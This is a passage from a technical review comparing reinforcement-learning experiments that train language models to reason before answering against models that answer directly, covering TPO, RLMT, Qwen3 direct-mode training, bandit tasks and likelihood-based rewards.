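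These gains show that a good thought state can greatly improve a model's answers, but the researchers supplied that state by writing correct partial sums into the prompt. A model working alone would have to choose to write the steps and then get three additions right before the last one, and the results don't show that these models would do so. The researchers also ran no reinforcement learning on the models, so they did not test the prediction that training would make them think more.

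One experiment used a small transformer in a five-by-five grid. The transformer was first trained to imitate an agent that walked to the lower right corner after emitting the symbol A and to the upper left corner after emitting B. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left. Emitting a symbol was a thought action because it had no effect on the grid. The pretrained agent learned much faster when it could emit symbols than when they were blocked, and agents without pretraining never learned the task. The successful agent emitted A, walked to the lower right, emitted B and walked to the upper left.

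Thought actions fell from about 30% of its steps to about 15%, or close to two per episode, and then levelled off. Unlike in the ten-state example, thinking did not disappear during this run. Evidence from a full-sized language model is more limited. In their *Thinking Leakage* experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that a single GRPO step on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 shifted the model's internal activations slightly in the direction associated with thinking.

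## Matched experiments with preference rewards

Several research groups have trained matched pairs of policies, one that reasons before answering and one that answers directly, on essays, advice and everyday chat. The judge that provides the reward is either a reward model or a language model that compares responses, and it receives only the final responses.

### Thought Preference Optimization

Wu, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking LLMs*, set out the basic experiment. Their method, Thought Preference Optimization (TPO), starts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model that normally answers directly. TPO then repeats this loop:

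1. Add an instruction to each user prompt telling the model to write its thoughts first and its response after a fixed marker.
2. Sample eight outputs per prompt and split each one at the marker.
3. Have the judge score the eight responses without the thoughts.
4. Pair the output that has the best-scoring response with the one that has the worst, keeping the thoughts in both.
5. Train on the pairs with DPO.
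6. Start again with the updated model and 5,000 new prompts.

Wu and colleagues ran up to four rounds of training. They added outputs with a missing or broken marker to the preference pairs as rejected examples, which taught the model to keep to the format. The direct baseline went through the same rounds with the same judge, data and loss, but without the instruction to think.

They hid the thoughts from the judge partly because no available judge could evaluate them, and training one would require records of human thinking, which are hard to collect and might not suit a language model. They also argued that the user only receives the response, so scoring thoughts separately would add an objective that might conflict with producing good responses. Hidden thoughts can also contain mistakes and abandoned drafts that nobody would want in a response.

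Judges often favour long responses, and repeated training amplifies that bias. In the direct baseline, responses grew by about 15% in a single round when nothing held them back. Wu and colleagues therefore adjusted each score $s$ using the length $l$ of the response:

$$s \leftarrow N(s) - \rho\,N(l),$$

where $N$ subtracts the mean of the eight samples and divides by their standard deviation. With $\rho=0.5$, a response that scores one standard deviation above the mean but is two standard deviations longer than the mean ends up with an adjusted score of zero, which is average. They usually set $\rho$ between 0 and 0.5, choosing the smallest value at which preferred responses were no longer than rejected ones.

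The main test was AlpacaEval 2, which uses a model judge to compare responses to 805 user prompts with those of a GPT-4 model, and adjusts the win rate for length. The starting model won 24.9% of comparisons. Telling it to think first, with no training, lowered this to 17.3%. After training, TPO reached 52.5% and the direct baseline reached 48.4%.

TPO was 6.6 points behind the direct baseline after one round, then ahead by 3.8 points after two, 7.3 after three and 2.4 after four. The reported gap of 4.1 points compares each method's best round. For a plain win rate on 805 prompts, the standard error from the choice of prompts alone is about 1.8 points, so a single gap of this size isn't decisive. Wu and colleagues also varied the judge, the training prompts and the wording of the instruction to think. TPO's best round beat the baseline's best round on AlpacaEval in all four configurations,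 by 1.8 to 4.1 points.

The results were less favourable to TPO on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult user requests. TPO's best configuration scored 37.3% and the direct baseline 33.0%, but TPO beat the baseline in only two of the four configurations. In one of the other two, the judge was the Self-Taught Evaluator, a 70-billion-parameter model that writes a comparison before choosing a winner. TPO peaked at 30.6% in that run and then fell to 24.3% in the fourth round, while the direct baseline reached 33.2%. On AlpacaEval, however, the same fourth-round TPO model led its baseline by 4.2 points. Response length may partly explain the difference between the benchmarks, because this judge needed stronger length control during training and only the AlpacaEval score corrects for length.

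Performance on mathematics got worse in some respects. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a direct model scored 77.6% after training and the TPO models scored between 70.6% and 78.5%. When the prompt asked for the number alone, the direct model scored 51.3%, down from 69.7% before training, and the TPO models scored between 10.2% and 43.4%. The lack of improvement in arithmetic is unsurprising, since only 2.2% of the training prompts were about mathematics and the judges did not check answers against a key. The TPO models' low scores when asked for the number alone are more surprising, because these models could reason privately before answering.

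TPO does not test whether a reward would lead a model to start thinking. The prompt tells the model to write thoughts, and the rejected examples include responses without them, so the policy has to think even in the first round, when thinking makes its responses worse. Hanna and Corrado's condition, that training selects thinking only if the policy already does better after it, therefore does not apply. Training did shorten the thoughts over four rounds, by 61% under a general instruction to think and by 30% under one that asked for a draft and an evaluation of it.

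### Reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking

Bhaskar and colleagues ran a much larger set of comparisons with newer training methods. In their approach, RL with Model-rewarded Thinking (RLMT), a reward model supplies the score. They did 40 training runs on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using DPO, PPO and GRPO.

Because these models do not write a separate block of reasoning by default, most runs began with a *warm start*, a short round of training on examples. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote responses to about 6,000 prompts. Its real reasoning is not available, so the researchers prompted it to write a plan before each response. The reasoning policies learned from the plans and responses, while the direct policies learned from the responses alone.

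Reinforcement learning then used about 7,500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with rewards from Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The GRPO runs sampled eight outputs per prompt and lasted 120 steps, with a KL coefficient of 0.001.

The largest gain came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, where the reasoning policy averaged 44.0 on three chat benchmarks and the policy that answered directly averaged 35.8. The reasoning policy scored 58.7 against 45.6 on AlpacaEval 2, 22.9 against 19.9 on Arena-Hard v2, and 50.4 against 42.0 on WildBench. (WildBench grades responses to 1,024 user prompts on a scale from −100 to 100, so the average is not a percentage.) Differences outside chat were small. The reasoning policy scored 84.3 against 83.6 on creative writing and 70.0 against 71.7 on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge.

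The published tables contain 18 matched pairs of policies trained with reinforcement learning. The reasoning policy has the higher chat average in 17 of them, and the remaining pair, Llama-3.1-8B trained with PPO, is tied at 25.2.

The scores before reinforcement learning help to show where the advantage came from. These are the chat averages for the GRPO runs:

| Starting model | Direct, before RL | Reasoning, before RL | Direct, after RL | Reasoning, after RL |
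|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 | 11.5 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 18.8 | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.5 | 19.4 | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.1 | 21.1 | 31.8 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no warm start | −28.4 | −28.7 | 9.8 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no warm start | −19.8 | −20.8 | 23.5 | 29.0 |

For the two base models with a warm start, the reasoning policy was already ahead before reinforcement learning, and its lead shrank during reinforcement learning. In the other four rows, reinforcement learning created or widened the gap. The runs without a warm start give the clearest evidence of this effect. Those base models received no examples of reasoning from other sources, and prompting them to reason gave them no advantage before training, but after training the reasoning policies led by 5.8 and 5.5 points.

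Results also depended on the training algorithm. Without a warm start, DPO left both kinds of Llama policy with very low chat scores, and PPO hardly improved either kind of Qwen policy. Bhaskar and colleagues trained a TPO model from the warm-started Llama-3.1-8B, which averaged 27.0 on chat. The direct policy trained with GRPO reached 32.1, so in this setting a better training method raised chat scores more than reasoning did.

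### Mathematics and the choice of reward model

The advantage in chat did not carry over to mathematics. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, every warm-started reasoning policy beat its direct counterpart before reinforcement learning, by 2.2 to 11.8 points. After GRPO, the direct policy scored higher for three of the four models. The largest reversal was in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the reasoning policy improved from 40.6% to 45.2% and the direct policy from 28.8% to 50.6%.

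Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the lack of a gain to the reward model, which was trained largely on general chat. When half of the training prompts were mathematics problems with checkable answers, the reasoning policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B scored 24.0% on MATH-500 and the direct policy scored 21.4%. The reasoning policy also still scored higher on AlpacaEval, 39.0 to 36.6, although both scores were well below those from training on chat alone.

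Changing the reward model had large effects on both policies. With ArmoRM, a weaker reward model, chat averages for Llama-3.1-8B barely rose above their starting points, to 14.8 with reasoning and 8.8 without. The reasoning policy also got worse outside chat, falling from 75.1 to 63.3 in creative writing and from 61.1 to 54.6 on MMLU-Redux. The direct policy lost only 4.0 points in creative writing and 0.8 on MMLU-Redux. ArmoRM was also one of the judges in the TPO experiments, where it produced the best AlpacaEval results, so it may be a weak reward model only in this training set-up.

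Skywork-V2, a stronger reward model, raised the chat averages to 39.0 with reasoning and 33.1 without. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that a strong reward model can maintain performance outside chat, but their results only partly support this. With Skywork-V2, the reasoning policy's MMLU-Redux score fell from 61.1 to 47.7, a bigger loss than with ArmoRM, while the direct policy's fell from 59.7 to 55.6. Such a large drop after a short training run is probably due more to how the model answers multiple-choice questions than to lost knowledge. Either way, the reward model gave the reasoning policy little incentive to keep getting these questions right.

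### Repetitions and failures

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained matched policies on the same warm-start and reinforcement-learning data as Bhaskar and colleagues. They used different reward models, built from HelpSteer3, a public dataset of human preferences, and again withheld the reasoning from them. They mainly studied how to convert a judge's comparisons into rewards, so they trained each kind of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct policy under 14 reward set-ups.

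The reasoning policy scored higher on AlpacaEval in all 14 set-ups. The best set-up gave 41.3% with reasoning and 34.8% without. However, the reasoning policy already led by 3.7 points before reinforcement learning, and its lead afterwards also averaged 3.7 points (range 2.6 to 6.5). On this evidence, reinforcement learning improved both policies about equally, and the advantage came from the warm start.

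That is hard to reconcile with the earlier result for the same model, where GRPO widened the AlpacaEval gap from 1.0 to 13.1 points. The reward models differed, and so did details such as how the researchers chose the final checkpoint. The direction of the effect looks reproducible for this model, but its size evidently depends on choices unrelated to reasoning. Even the mathematics result changed direction. In this repetition, the reasoning policy was ahead on MATH-500 by 1.0 to 3.6 points in every set-up.

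Results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were more mixed. Wang and colleagues trained it under seven reward set-ups, and the reasoning policy scored higher than the non-reasoning one on AlpacaEval in five of them. On MMLU-Redux it scored lower in all seven, by between 0.9 and 6.4 points, though it was already 2.4 points behind before training. On MATH-500 it scored higher in three. Anyone deciding whether to train this model to reason would have to weigh a small and uncertain gain in chat against a fairly reliable loss in general knowledge.

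Released models also gain little from reasoning on open-ended tasks. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Qwen3 and DeepSeek models on two writing benchmarks. Reasoning raised the writing scores by only 0.3% to 1.2% in relative terms, while it doubled or tripled scores on the 2025 AIME mathematics exam. The writing scores had less room to rise, because they started between 71 and 80 out of 100 and the AIME scores started between 21 and 44, but that cannot explain why they rose so little.

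This is weaker evidence about training than a matched experiment would give, because only the Qwen3-8B comparison used one model in two modes, and nobody trained those modes separately on writing. Still, it suggests that reasoning learned mainly on other tasks adds little to writing. Liu and colleagues found that when writing, the models mostly planned and rarely checked or revised their work, though they did check and revise in mathematics.

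Bhaskar and colleagues found something similar in chat. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned its reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, scored −10.2 on WildBench, far below their own reasoning models of the same size. Training another mathematics-focused model, OpenThinker2-7B, with RLMT raised its WildBench score from 15.8 to 21.7. Reasoning seems to help chat most when the model is trained with rewards for its chat responses.

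*Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites experiments on small vision-language models in which GRPO with explicit reasoning did worse on some tasks than GRPO with direct answers.

### What the matched designs isolate

A reasoning policy does more computation before it answers. The RLMT model trained from Llama-3.1-8B writes an average of about 260 reasoning tokens per prompt, and the direct policy gets no equivalent extra computation. The experiments therefore measure the combined effect of the extra computation and of training the model to use it. That may be the right comparison for a user who only wants better responses. A useful additional baseline for claims about reasoning itself would be a direct policy that uses the same number of tokens to write several responses and submits the one with the highest reward-model score.

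Generating extra tokens before answering is not enough to improve a model's answers. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 42.0 on AlpacaEval when it answered directly and 21.8 when Bhaskar and colleagues prompted it to plan first, the same pattern Wu and colleagues saw in their untrained 8-billion-parameter model. After training, the amount of reasoning matters. Cutting the RLMT model off at 127 tokens of reasoning lowered its chat average from 35.4 to 27.2, below the direct policy's 32.1. Prompting it to continue past 512 tokens raised the average to 37.5. The cut-off test somewhat exaggerates the value of length, because a plan that stops halfway is worse than one written to be short.

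The warm start also complicates the comparison because, although both policies are trained on the same Gemini responses, only the reasoning policy is trained on Gemini's plans. Some of its advantage may therefore come from imitating a stronger model's planning. Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the Llama-3.1-8B experiment with examples from GPT-4.1-mini, which is not a reasoning model, and the reasoning policy again did better, scoring 36.7 to the direct policy's 33.2 in chat. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on Gemini in particular. But the reasoning policy was still trained on more text, so the runs without a warm start are stronger evidence.

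Direct policies can also show their working in the response. Wu and colleagues found that their starting model sometimes wrote out lines of arithmetic on GSM8K even when told to output only a number. Training can strengthen this habit, as Zhu and colleagues found when Qwen3's direct mode became more like its reasoning mode. The comparison in mathematics is therefore partly between hidden and visible working. This is less of a problem for poems and emails, where a visible plan would spoil the response. That may be one reason why the matched experiments favour reasoning more clearly in chat than in mathematics.

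Finally, models judge the responses both in training and in most of the evaluations. The judges are different models, but they may have similar preferences, so a policy trained to score well with one will often score well with another. IFEval does not need a model as judge, because a program can verify whether a response follows its instructions, such as avoiding commas. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 75.6 on IFEval before any training. After the warm start and GRPO, the direct policy scored 61.2 and the reasoning policy 57.1, although both received much higher scores from the chat judges than before. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward model, which has trouble telling whether a response follows such instructions.

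A model can also score highly with a judge while its outputs lose variety. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes a run in which 94% of the outputs from the best-rated checkpoint began with the same line. A reasoning policy might find such habits sooner than one that answers directly. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this separately with a deliberately flawed reward.

They also ran a blind test in which people ranked three models' responses to 50 WildBench prompts. The reasoning policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B beat its direct counterpart 62% of the time and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 60% of the time. The researchers noticed no significant difference in length between the two smaller models' responses, so length is unlikely to explain the preference. With only 50 prompts, though, the 95% confidence interval around 62% runs from about 48% to 75%. If the two smaller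 models were equally likely to win, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 12% of the time.

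## Matched experiments on questions with checkable answers

The mixed results in mathematics may arise partly because direct policies can include their working in the response. If rewarding correct final answers reinforces this behaviour, a policy that starts out direct will reason more in its responses during training, making it a poor baseline for measuring what a separate block of reasoning adds.

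### Training Qwen3 in its direct mode

Zhu and colleagues looked for this drift in the hybrid model Qwen3, using versions with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained each model only in its direct mode, using GRPO on mathematics problems with known answers, and tested it on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024.

The direct-mode accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.17 to 0.43. The original model scored 0.74 in its reasoning mode, so training closed a little under half of the gap between the two modes. The responses changed at all three sizes:

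| Model | Tokens per response | Reflective expressions per response | Think win rate after training | Activation shift after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,500 → 4,700 | 1.2 → 3.3 | 84% | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3,000 → 6,300 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 86% | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2,700 → 7,200 | 1.3 → 13.0 | 94% | 0.56 |

In reasoning mode, the original models averaged 16,000 to 18,000 tokens and about 120 to 130 reflective expressions, such as "wait" and "alternatively", per response, so training had closed only part of the gap between the direct and reasoning modes. The training limit of about 8,000 tokens may have held the largest model back, since late in training up to 14% of its responses reached the limit.

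The *think win rate* uses the original model $\pi_0$ to measure how much a response resembles reasoning text. Each response $y$ gets the score

$$s(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\Big[\log\pi_0(y\mid\text{reasoning-mode prompt})-\log\pi_0(y\mid\text{direct-mode prompt})\Big],$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The win rate is the chance that a random response from the trained model scores higher than a random direct-mode response from the original model. It starts at 50% by construction, and genuine reasoning text reaches 100%. For the largest model, the scores of the original's reasoning text and its direct responses differ by only about 0.08 per token, so a small, consistent shift is enough for a high win rate. A rate of 94% does not mean that a response is 94% of the way to reasoning text.

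The *activation shift* compares the numbers that a middle layer of the network computes while reading a text. Let $v$ be the average change in these activations when the original model's prompt switches from direct to reasoning mode, and let $\delta$ be the average change that training causes in direct mode. The shift is

$$\alpha=\frac{\langle\delta,v\rangle}{\lVert v\rVert^2}.$$

A value of 0 means no movement towards reasoning mode, and 1 means movement as large as that from switching the mode. Both changes are measured on the same fixed texts, so the trained model's longer responses cannot affect the result. Training also moved the largest model's activations at right angles to $v$, by 0.58 on the same scale, so the model changed in other ways too.

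### Testing whether the gain comes from the old reasoning mode

Zhu and colleagues call the effect *thinking leakage*, meaning that reinforcement learning in direct mode reactivates reasoning the model already had in its other mode. A model that had learned new ways to solve problems might also write longer and more reflective responses, so the measurements above cannot distinguish the two explanations. The researchers therefore intervened directly on the largest model.

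In their simplest test, the researchers multiplied the weight change from training by a constant. If training changes the weights from $W_0$ to $W_0+\Delta W$, the scaled model uses $W_0+c\,\Delta W$ with $c>1$ and needs no further training. Accuracy rose from 0.43 at $c=1$ to 0.72 at $c=3$, then fell at larger $c$ as more responses reached the token limit. The weight change after 15 training steps had hardly improved accuracy by itself (0.19), but multiplying it by seven raised accuracy to 0.68. No setting exceeded the original reasoning mode's accuracy of 0.74, even though the researchers tried the values of $c$ on the same 90 problems, which tends to inflate the best score.

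The exaggerated models also began to write the marker that closes a reasoning block. In direct mode, the prompt already contains an empty, closed block, and the reward does not depend on the marker. The original model never wrote it in 1,260 direct responses, but at $c=3$ it appeared in 51% of responses. Across all the exaggerated models, the marker typically came 91% of the way through the response, compared with 92% in the original reasoning mode. A newly learned method would be unlikely to reproduce this detail, although the trained model at $c=1$, like the original model in direct mode, did not write the marker.

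The second test, *activation patching*, replaces part of one model's activations with another's while it writes. Using only the original model, Zhu and colleagues found eight directions at each layer that best separate the two modes. The trained model then generated responses while the original processed the same tokens alongside it, and at every layer except the last they replaced the trained model's values along those eight directions with the original's. They also did the reverse. All responses were in direct mode:

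| Model writing the response | Replaced directions | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.189 | 2,700 |
| Trained | none | 0.411 | 7,000 |
| Trained | eight that separate the modes | 0.244 | 4,200 |
| Trained | eight with the most variation in direct mode | 0.361 | 6,200 |
| Trained | eight random ones | 0.417 | 6,900 |
| Original | eight that separate the modes | 0.300 | 4,500 |

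Restoring the original values along the mode-separating directions removed 0.167 of the 0.222 gain, or 75%. Giving the original model the trained values transferred 50% of the gain. These percentages are rough, because each accuracy comes from 180 responses and has a standard error of up to about 0.04. The researchers had chosen the high-variation control as their main comparison in advance. The difference between 0.244 and that control's 0.361 is about 2.4 standard errors.

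Patching also made the responses much shorter. If the eight directions control how long the model works on a problem, removing them would hurt any method that needs long working, including a new one. The closing markers are harder to explain this way, as are the results for attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Preventing the 5% of heads that attend most to the empty block from reading it moved the original model 0.78 of the way to reasoning mode, compared with 0.03 for random heads. Copying the output of one of those top heads from the trained model into the original reproduced 44% of the activation shift.

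Another result suggests that training did more than strengthen a single direction in the model's activations. When Zhu and colleagues added a reasoning direction to the original model's activations at half strength, the model used about as many reflective expressions as the trained model, but its accuracy was 0.29, compared with the trained model's 0.43. Adding the direction at full strength raised accuracy to 0.60, with 24% of responses hitting the token limit.

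The evidence for leakage in this model is therefore strong, though it does not rule out some new learning. The study did not include a run that trained the reasoning mode, so we cannot tell which mode would have gained more. It does show that a higher direct-mode score is weak evidence of a new ability when the same model already scores better in its reasoning mode.

### Why GRPO favours reasoning-like text

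Training pushed the model towards reasoning even though the reward in these runs depended only on the final answer. To investigate why, Zhu and colleagues sampled 20 direct responses from the original 8-billion-parameter model for each of 256 training questions and divided them into groups of five. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the right ones looked slightly more like reasoning text. Their think win rate was higher than that of the wrong ones by 5.9 percentage points in groups with one right answer and by 1.6 to 2.5 points in the other mixed groups.

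The pattern across questions looks stronger but has less effect on training. Right answers had a win rate of 57.8% in groups with only one success, where they receive the largest advantages, and 40.5% in groups with four successes. Both right and wrong answers tend to contain more reasoning-like text when the question is harder. Because the advantages in each group sum to zero, these differences between questions cancel, leaving only the contrast between right and wrong answers to the same question.

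One update computed from these responses increased $\alpha$ by 0.0075. With the advantages shuffled within each group, the same procedure reduced $\alpha$ by 0.0022, and with an equal positive weight on every response, it increased $\alpha$ by only 0.0006. The change in $\alpha$ therefore depends on which responses the update rewards. An increase of 0.0075 is small, but about 75 such updates in the same direction would produce the measured shift of 0.56, and the training run had 268 updates (67 steps of four).

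Wen and colleagues' theorem predicts this if reasoning-like responses are correct more often. Hanna and Corrado's condition for selecting thinking also holds, because Qwen3 already answered better after reasoning.

### Tasks where a reasoning block adds little

Reasoning did not improve results in a structural engineering task. In *OraclePhys*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to read a description of a steel frame and rank its storeys by how much each would deform under a sideways load. An engineering simulation computed the correct ranking. After GRPO, the policy that reasoned first identified the most deformed storey in 70.7% of 150 test frames, and the policy that answered directly did so in 76.0%. The difference was not significant ($p=0.27$), and its 95% confidence interval ran from 13.3 points in favour of the direct policy to 2.7 points in favour of the reasoning policy.

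The comparison is not entirely even. Both policies started from a model trained on thousands of examples that contained only the ranking. This training had disabled the model's reasoning mode, so every attempt to reason ran to the token limit without reaching an answer. Li and colleagues restored the mode with 4,000 short explanations that a program had written from the simulation's results. The repair reduced the model's accuracy when answering without reasoning from 74.7% to 67.3%, a larger drop than the final gap between the two policies.

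Reinforcement learning also had very little effect here. The direct policy improved by only 1.3 points, and GRPO at this low learning rate left accuracy on unseen frames roughly flat in most of the other runs. The result is therefore mainly evidence about the preceding supervised training, where adding brief, templated reasoning to a model that had already learned to answer directly did not help. It is much weaker evidence about what a reward could do with reasoning that the model had developed itself.

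The gain was also small when a model had to choose between existing solutions. In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train small Qwen2.5 base models to produce one final answer to a mathematics problem, given five candidate solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0.05 for a wrong answer in the proper format. The researchers trained one version with a reasoning block and one without.

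| Size of model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | 49.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 51.3% | 50.0% |
| 3 billion | 55.2% | 53.9% |

These are averages over five benchmarks, two of which contain only 30 and 40 problems. For the largest model, the two versions differ by 1.28 points, and 1.17 of those points come from one extra success on each of these two small benchmarks. With ten candidates instead of five, the largest model did slightly better without reasoning (55.4% to 55.0%), but the middle-sized model did 3.7 points better with reasoning.

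The reasoning policy also stopped reasoning. Its outputs quickly shortened during training, and it often filled the reasoning block by copying placeholder text from its instructions. After training, the comparison was largely between two policies that answered directly, one of which still wrote an almost empty reasoning block. Qi and colleagues suggest that the candidate solutions made further reasoning less useful. They used the original form of GRPO, which divides by output length, and this may have sped up the decline by favouring short, correct outputs.

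### A decision task with a strict output limit

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) made sure that their direct policy could not reason in its response. Their main task was a *multi-armed bandit*, a standard test of how well an agent balances trying new options against repeating good ones. The model pressed one of ten buttons on each of 50 turns, and each button gave a random score around its own fixed average. The model saw its earlier presses and scores, and its reward came from the simulated scores instead of an answer key.

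The researchers trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma2 model with a PPO-style objective. The reasoning policy could write up to 256 tokens per turn, including its choice. They told the direct policy to write only its choice and limited it to 16 tokens to keep it from reasoning anyway. They measured regret, the total shortfall against always pressing the best button. On this measure, the direct policy after training barely matched the untrained model with reasoning.

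Before training, models of all three sizes tried only about 25% of the ten buttons when they answered directly. When they reasoned first, the 2-billion-parameter model tried 40%, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 65%. A model that settles early on a mediocre button cannot learn that a better one exists. Reinforcement learning with reasoning raised the share of buttons the smallest model tried by 12 percentage points.

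Schmied and colleagues also trained the model to imitate 32,000 games played by a near-optimal algorithm, which adds a bonus to the average payment of buttons it has seldom tried. Imitating only the choices worked about as well as imitating the choices with written calculations, and both came close to the algorithm's own regret. So the network had enough computation to play well without reasoning if it had good examples. Reasoning seems to have helped mainly by leading the model to try better choices, which reinforcement learning could then reward.

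### Why the results differ

Reasoning helps most when the prompt does not already contain the steps that lead to the answer. Qi and colleagues' prompts included candidate solutions that contained these steps. Their largest model answered 93.3% of grade-school problems correctly, and it got 87.7% of all the problems right by copying the answer from a candidate. When they removed the last 10% of every candidate, including the final answer, accuracy averaged over the five benchmarks fell from 56.1% to 34.5%. A version first trained on explanations written by another model scored 47.1% on the shortened candidates, although it had done slightly worse on the complete ones. Some of its advantage may come from the extra training examples, but one would expect this reversal if reasoning matters more when the model has to finish the solution itself.

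The amount of text a policy may write also matters. Schmied and colleagues trained more bandit policies with instructions to reason, but varied the token limit per turn. With 16 or 64 tokens, the policy learned to write short explanations that did not help, and it performed about as badly as the direct policy. With 512 tokens, it wrote more as training went on and matched the performance of the 9-billion-parameter model trained with 256.

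The starting model affects which behaviour training can strengthen. Qwen3 had an effective reasoning mode that its direct-mode prompt only suppressed, so a modest incentive from the reward was enough to restore some of it. The 1.7-billion-parameter version had a less accurate reasoning mode (0.43) and a smaller activation shift. Li and colleagues started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, but their supervised training had broken its reasoning mode before reinforcement learning began. That could explain why their policies had so little useful reasoning to build on, though the low learning rate is an equally plausible cause.

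### Output limits as an experimental control

In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the gap between the original reasoning mode and the direct mode fell from 0.57 before training to 0.31 afterwards. The patching results suggest that most of the direct mode's improvement depended on reasoning in the response. The gap can therefore understate how useful reasoning is when the direct policy is unlimited.

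The bandit experiment used the output limit to prevent this, and it also tested a reasoning policy under the same limit:

| Instruction | 16 tokens per turn | 256 tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | poor | no result reported |
| Reason first | poor | much better |

The instruction to reason had little effect on its own (left column), but a larger response limit helped a policy told to reason (bottom row). The empty cell is for a direct policy with the larger limit. That policy could have started to reason in its response, as Qwen3 did with a far larger limit. Without that run, it is unclear how much of the benefit depended on the instruction and how much on the larger limit.

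A strict limit only works for short answers. The name of a button fits into 16 tokens, but an essay, a proof or a computer program does not, and a limit long enough for those also leaves room for reasoning. The limit must also apply during training. If it applies only in the final test, it will cut off a direct policy that has learned to reason at length before answering, making that policy look worse than if it had been trained to be brief. For longer tasks, researchers can require a fixed answer format, as Li and colleagues did with their rankings, or track the length and content of the direct policy's responses throughout training. A rise in length like Qwen3's would show that the policy was no longer answering directly.

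## Experiments that change what is rewarded

The matched experiments compared policies that reason with policies that don't, and most scored the final responses of both in the same way. Other researchers keep the reasoning and change the scoring. They do this because many tasks have no automatic check, a single score gives little information about which part of a long output was useful, and long reasoning takes a lot of compute to generate. Each new scoring method also rewards some text that is not correct reasoning.

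### Rewarding reasoning that makes a known answer likely

Many datasets contain a reference answer $y^*$ that a program cannot easily compare with a new answer, such as a written proof. The reward for reasoning $z$ can then be the log-probability that the model gives to the reference after that reasoning:

$$r(z)=\log\pi(y^*\mid x,z).$$

To compute it, the software appends the reference answer to the sampled reasoning and reads off the probability of each token in that answer. The policy does not have to write its own answer.

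Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, start from the goal of raising $\log\pi(y^*\mid x)$, which counts every chain of reasoning that could lead to the reference. This is the log of an average over reasoning, and a few samples cannot give an unbiased estimate of its gradient. Jensen's inequality provides a substitute. The logarithm is concave, so the log of an average is never less than the average of the logs:

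$$\log\pi(y^*\mid x)=\log\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi(y^*\mid x,z)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\pi(y^*\mid x,z)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the average reward, so raising it raises a lower bound on the original goal. The two sides are equal only if $y^*$ is equally likely after every chain of reasoning the model might write.

In the earlier example, careful reasoning makes up 20% of outputs and gives the right answer with probability 0.9, while quick reasoning gives it with probability 0.3. The left-hand side is $\log 0.42=-0.87$ and the right-hand side is $0.2\log0.9+0.8\log0.3=-0.98$. Tang and colleagues tighten the bound by averaging the probabilities from several samples before taking the logarithm. With two samples, the bound rises from −0.98 to −0.94.

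The gradient of the simple bound has two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log\pi(y^*\mid x,z)\,\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x)+\nabla\log\pi(y^*\mid x,z)\big].$$

The first term is the usual policy gradient for the reasoning, with the log-probability as its reward. The second term trains the model to write the reference answer after the reasoning it sampled. A direct policy has no reasoning $z$, so the first term vanishes and the second becomes $\nabla\log\pi(y^*\mid x)$, which is ordinary supervised learning on the reference answers. Under this reward, comparing a reasoning policy with a direct one means comparing reinforcement learning with supervised learning.

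Leaving out the logarithm makes the reward the probability itself, $\pi(y^*\mid x,z)$. Its average is the success rate, as with a 0-or-1 check for an exact match, but it removes the randomness of sampling an answer. In the example, 26% of samples pushed the odds of careful reasoning the wrong way with a response-only reward. With the probability reward, no samples do, because every careful one has an advantage of +0.48 and every quick one has −0.12.

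#### Short and long answers

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5, first using two sets of short-answer mathematics problems, MATH and DeepScaleR. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of correct answers when the model always picks the most likely next token, and the second is the percentage when it samples tokens according to their probabilities.

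| Model and problems | Reward for a checked answer | Probability reward | Log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7 / 41.4 | 44.2 / 41.4 | 43.3 / 34.7 |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9 / 55.4 | 56.5 / 53.3 | 56.8 / 44.2 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6 / 28.5 | 31.8 / 28.5 | 32.4 / 18.0 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3 / 38.6 | 38.7 / 36.8 | 37.9 / 25.8 |

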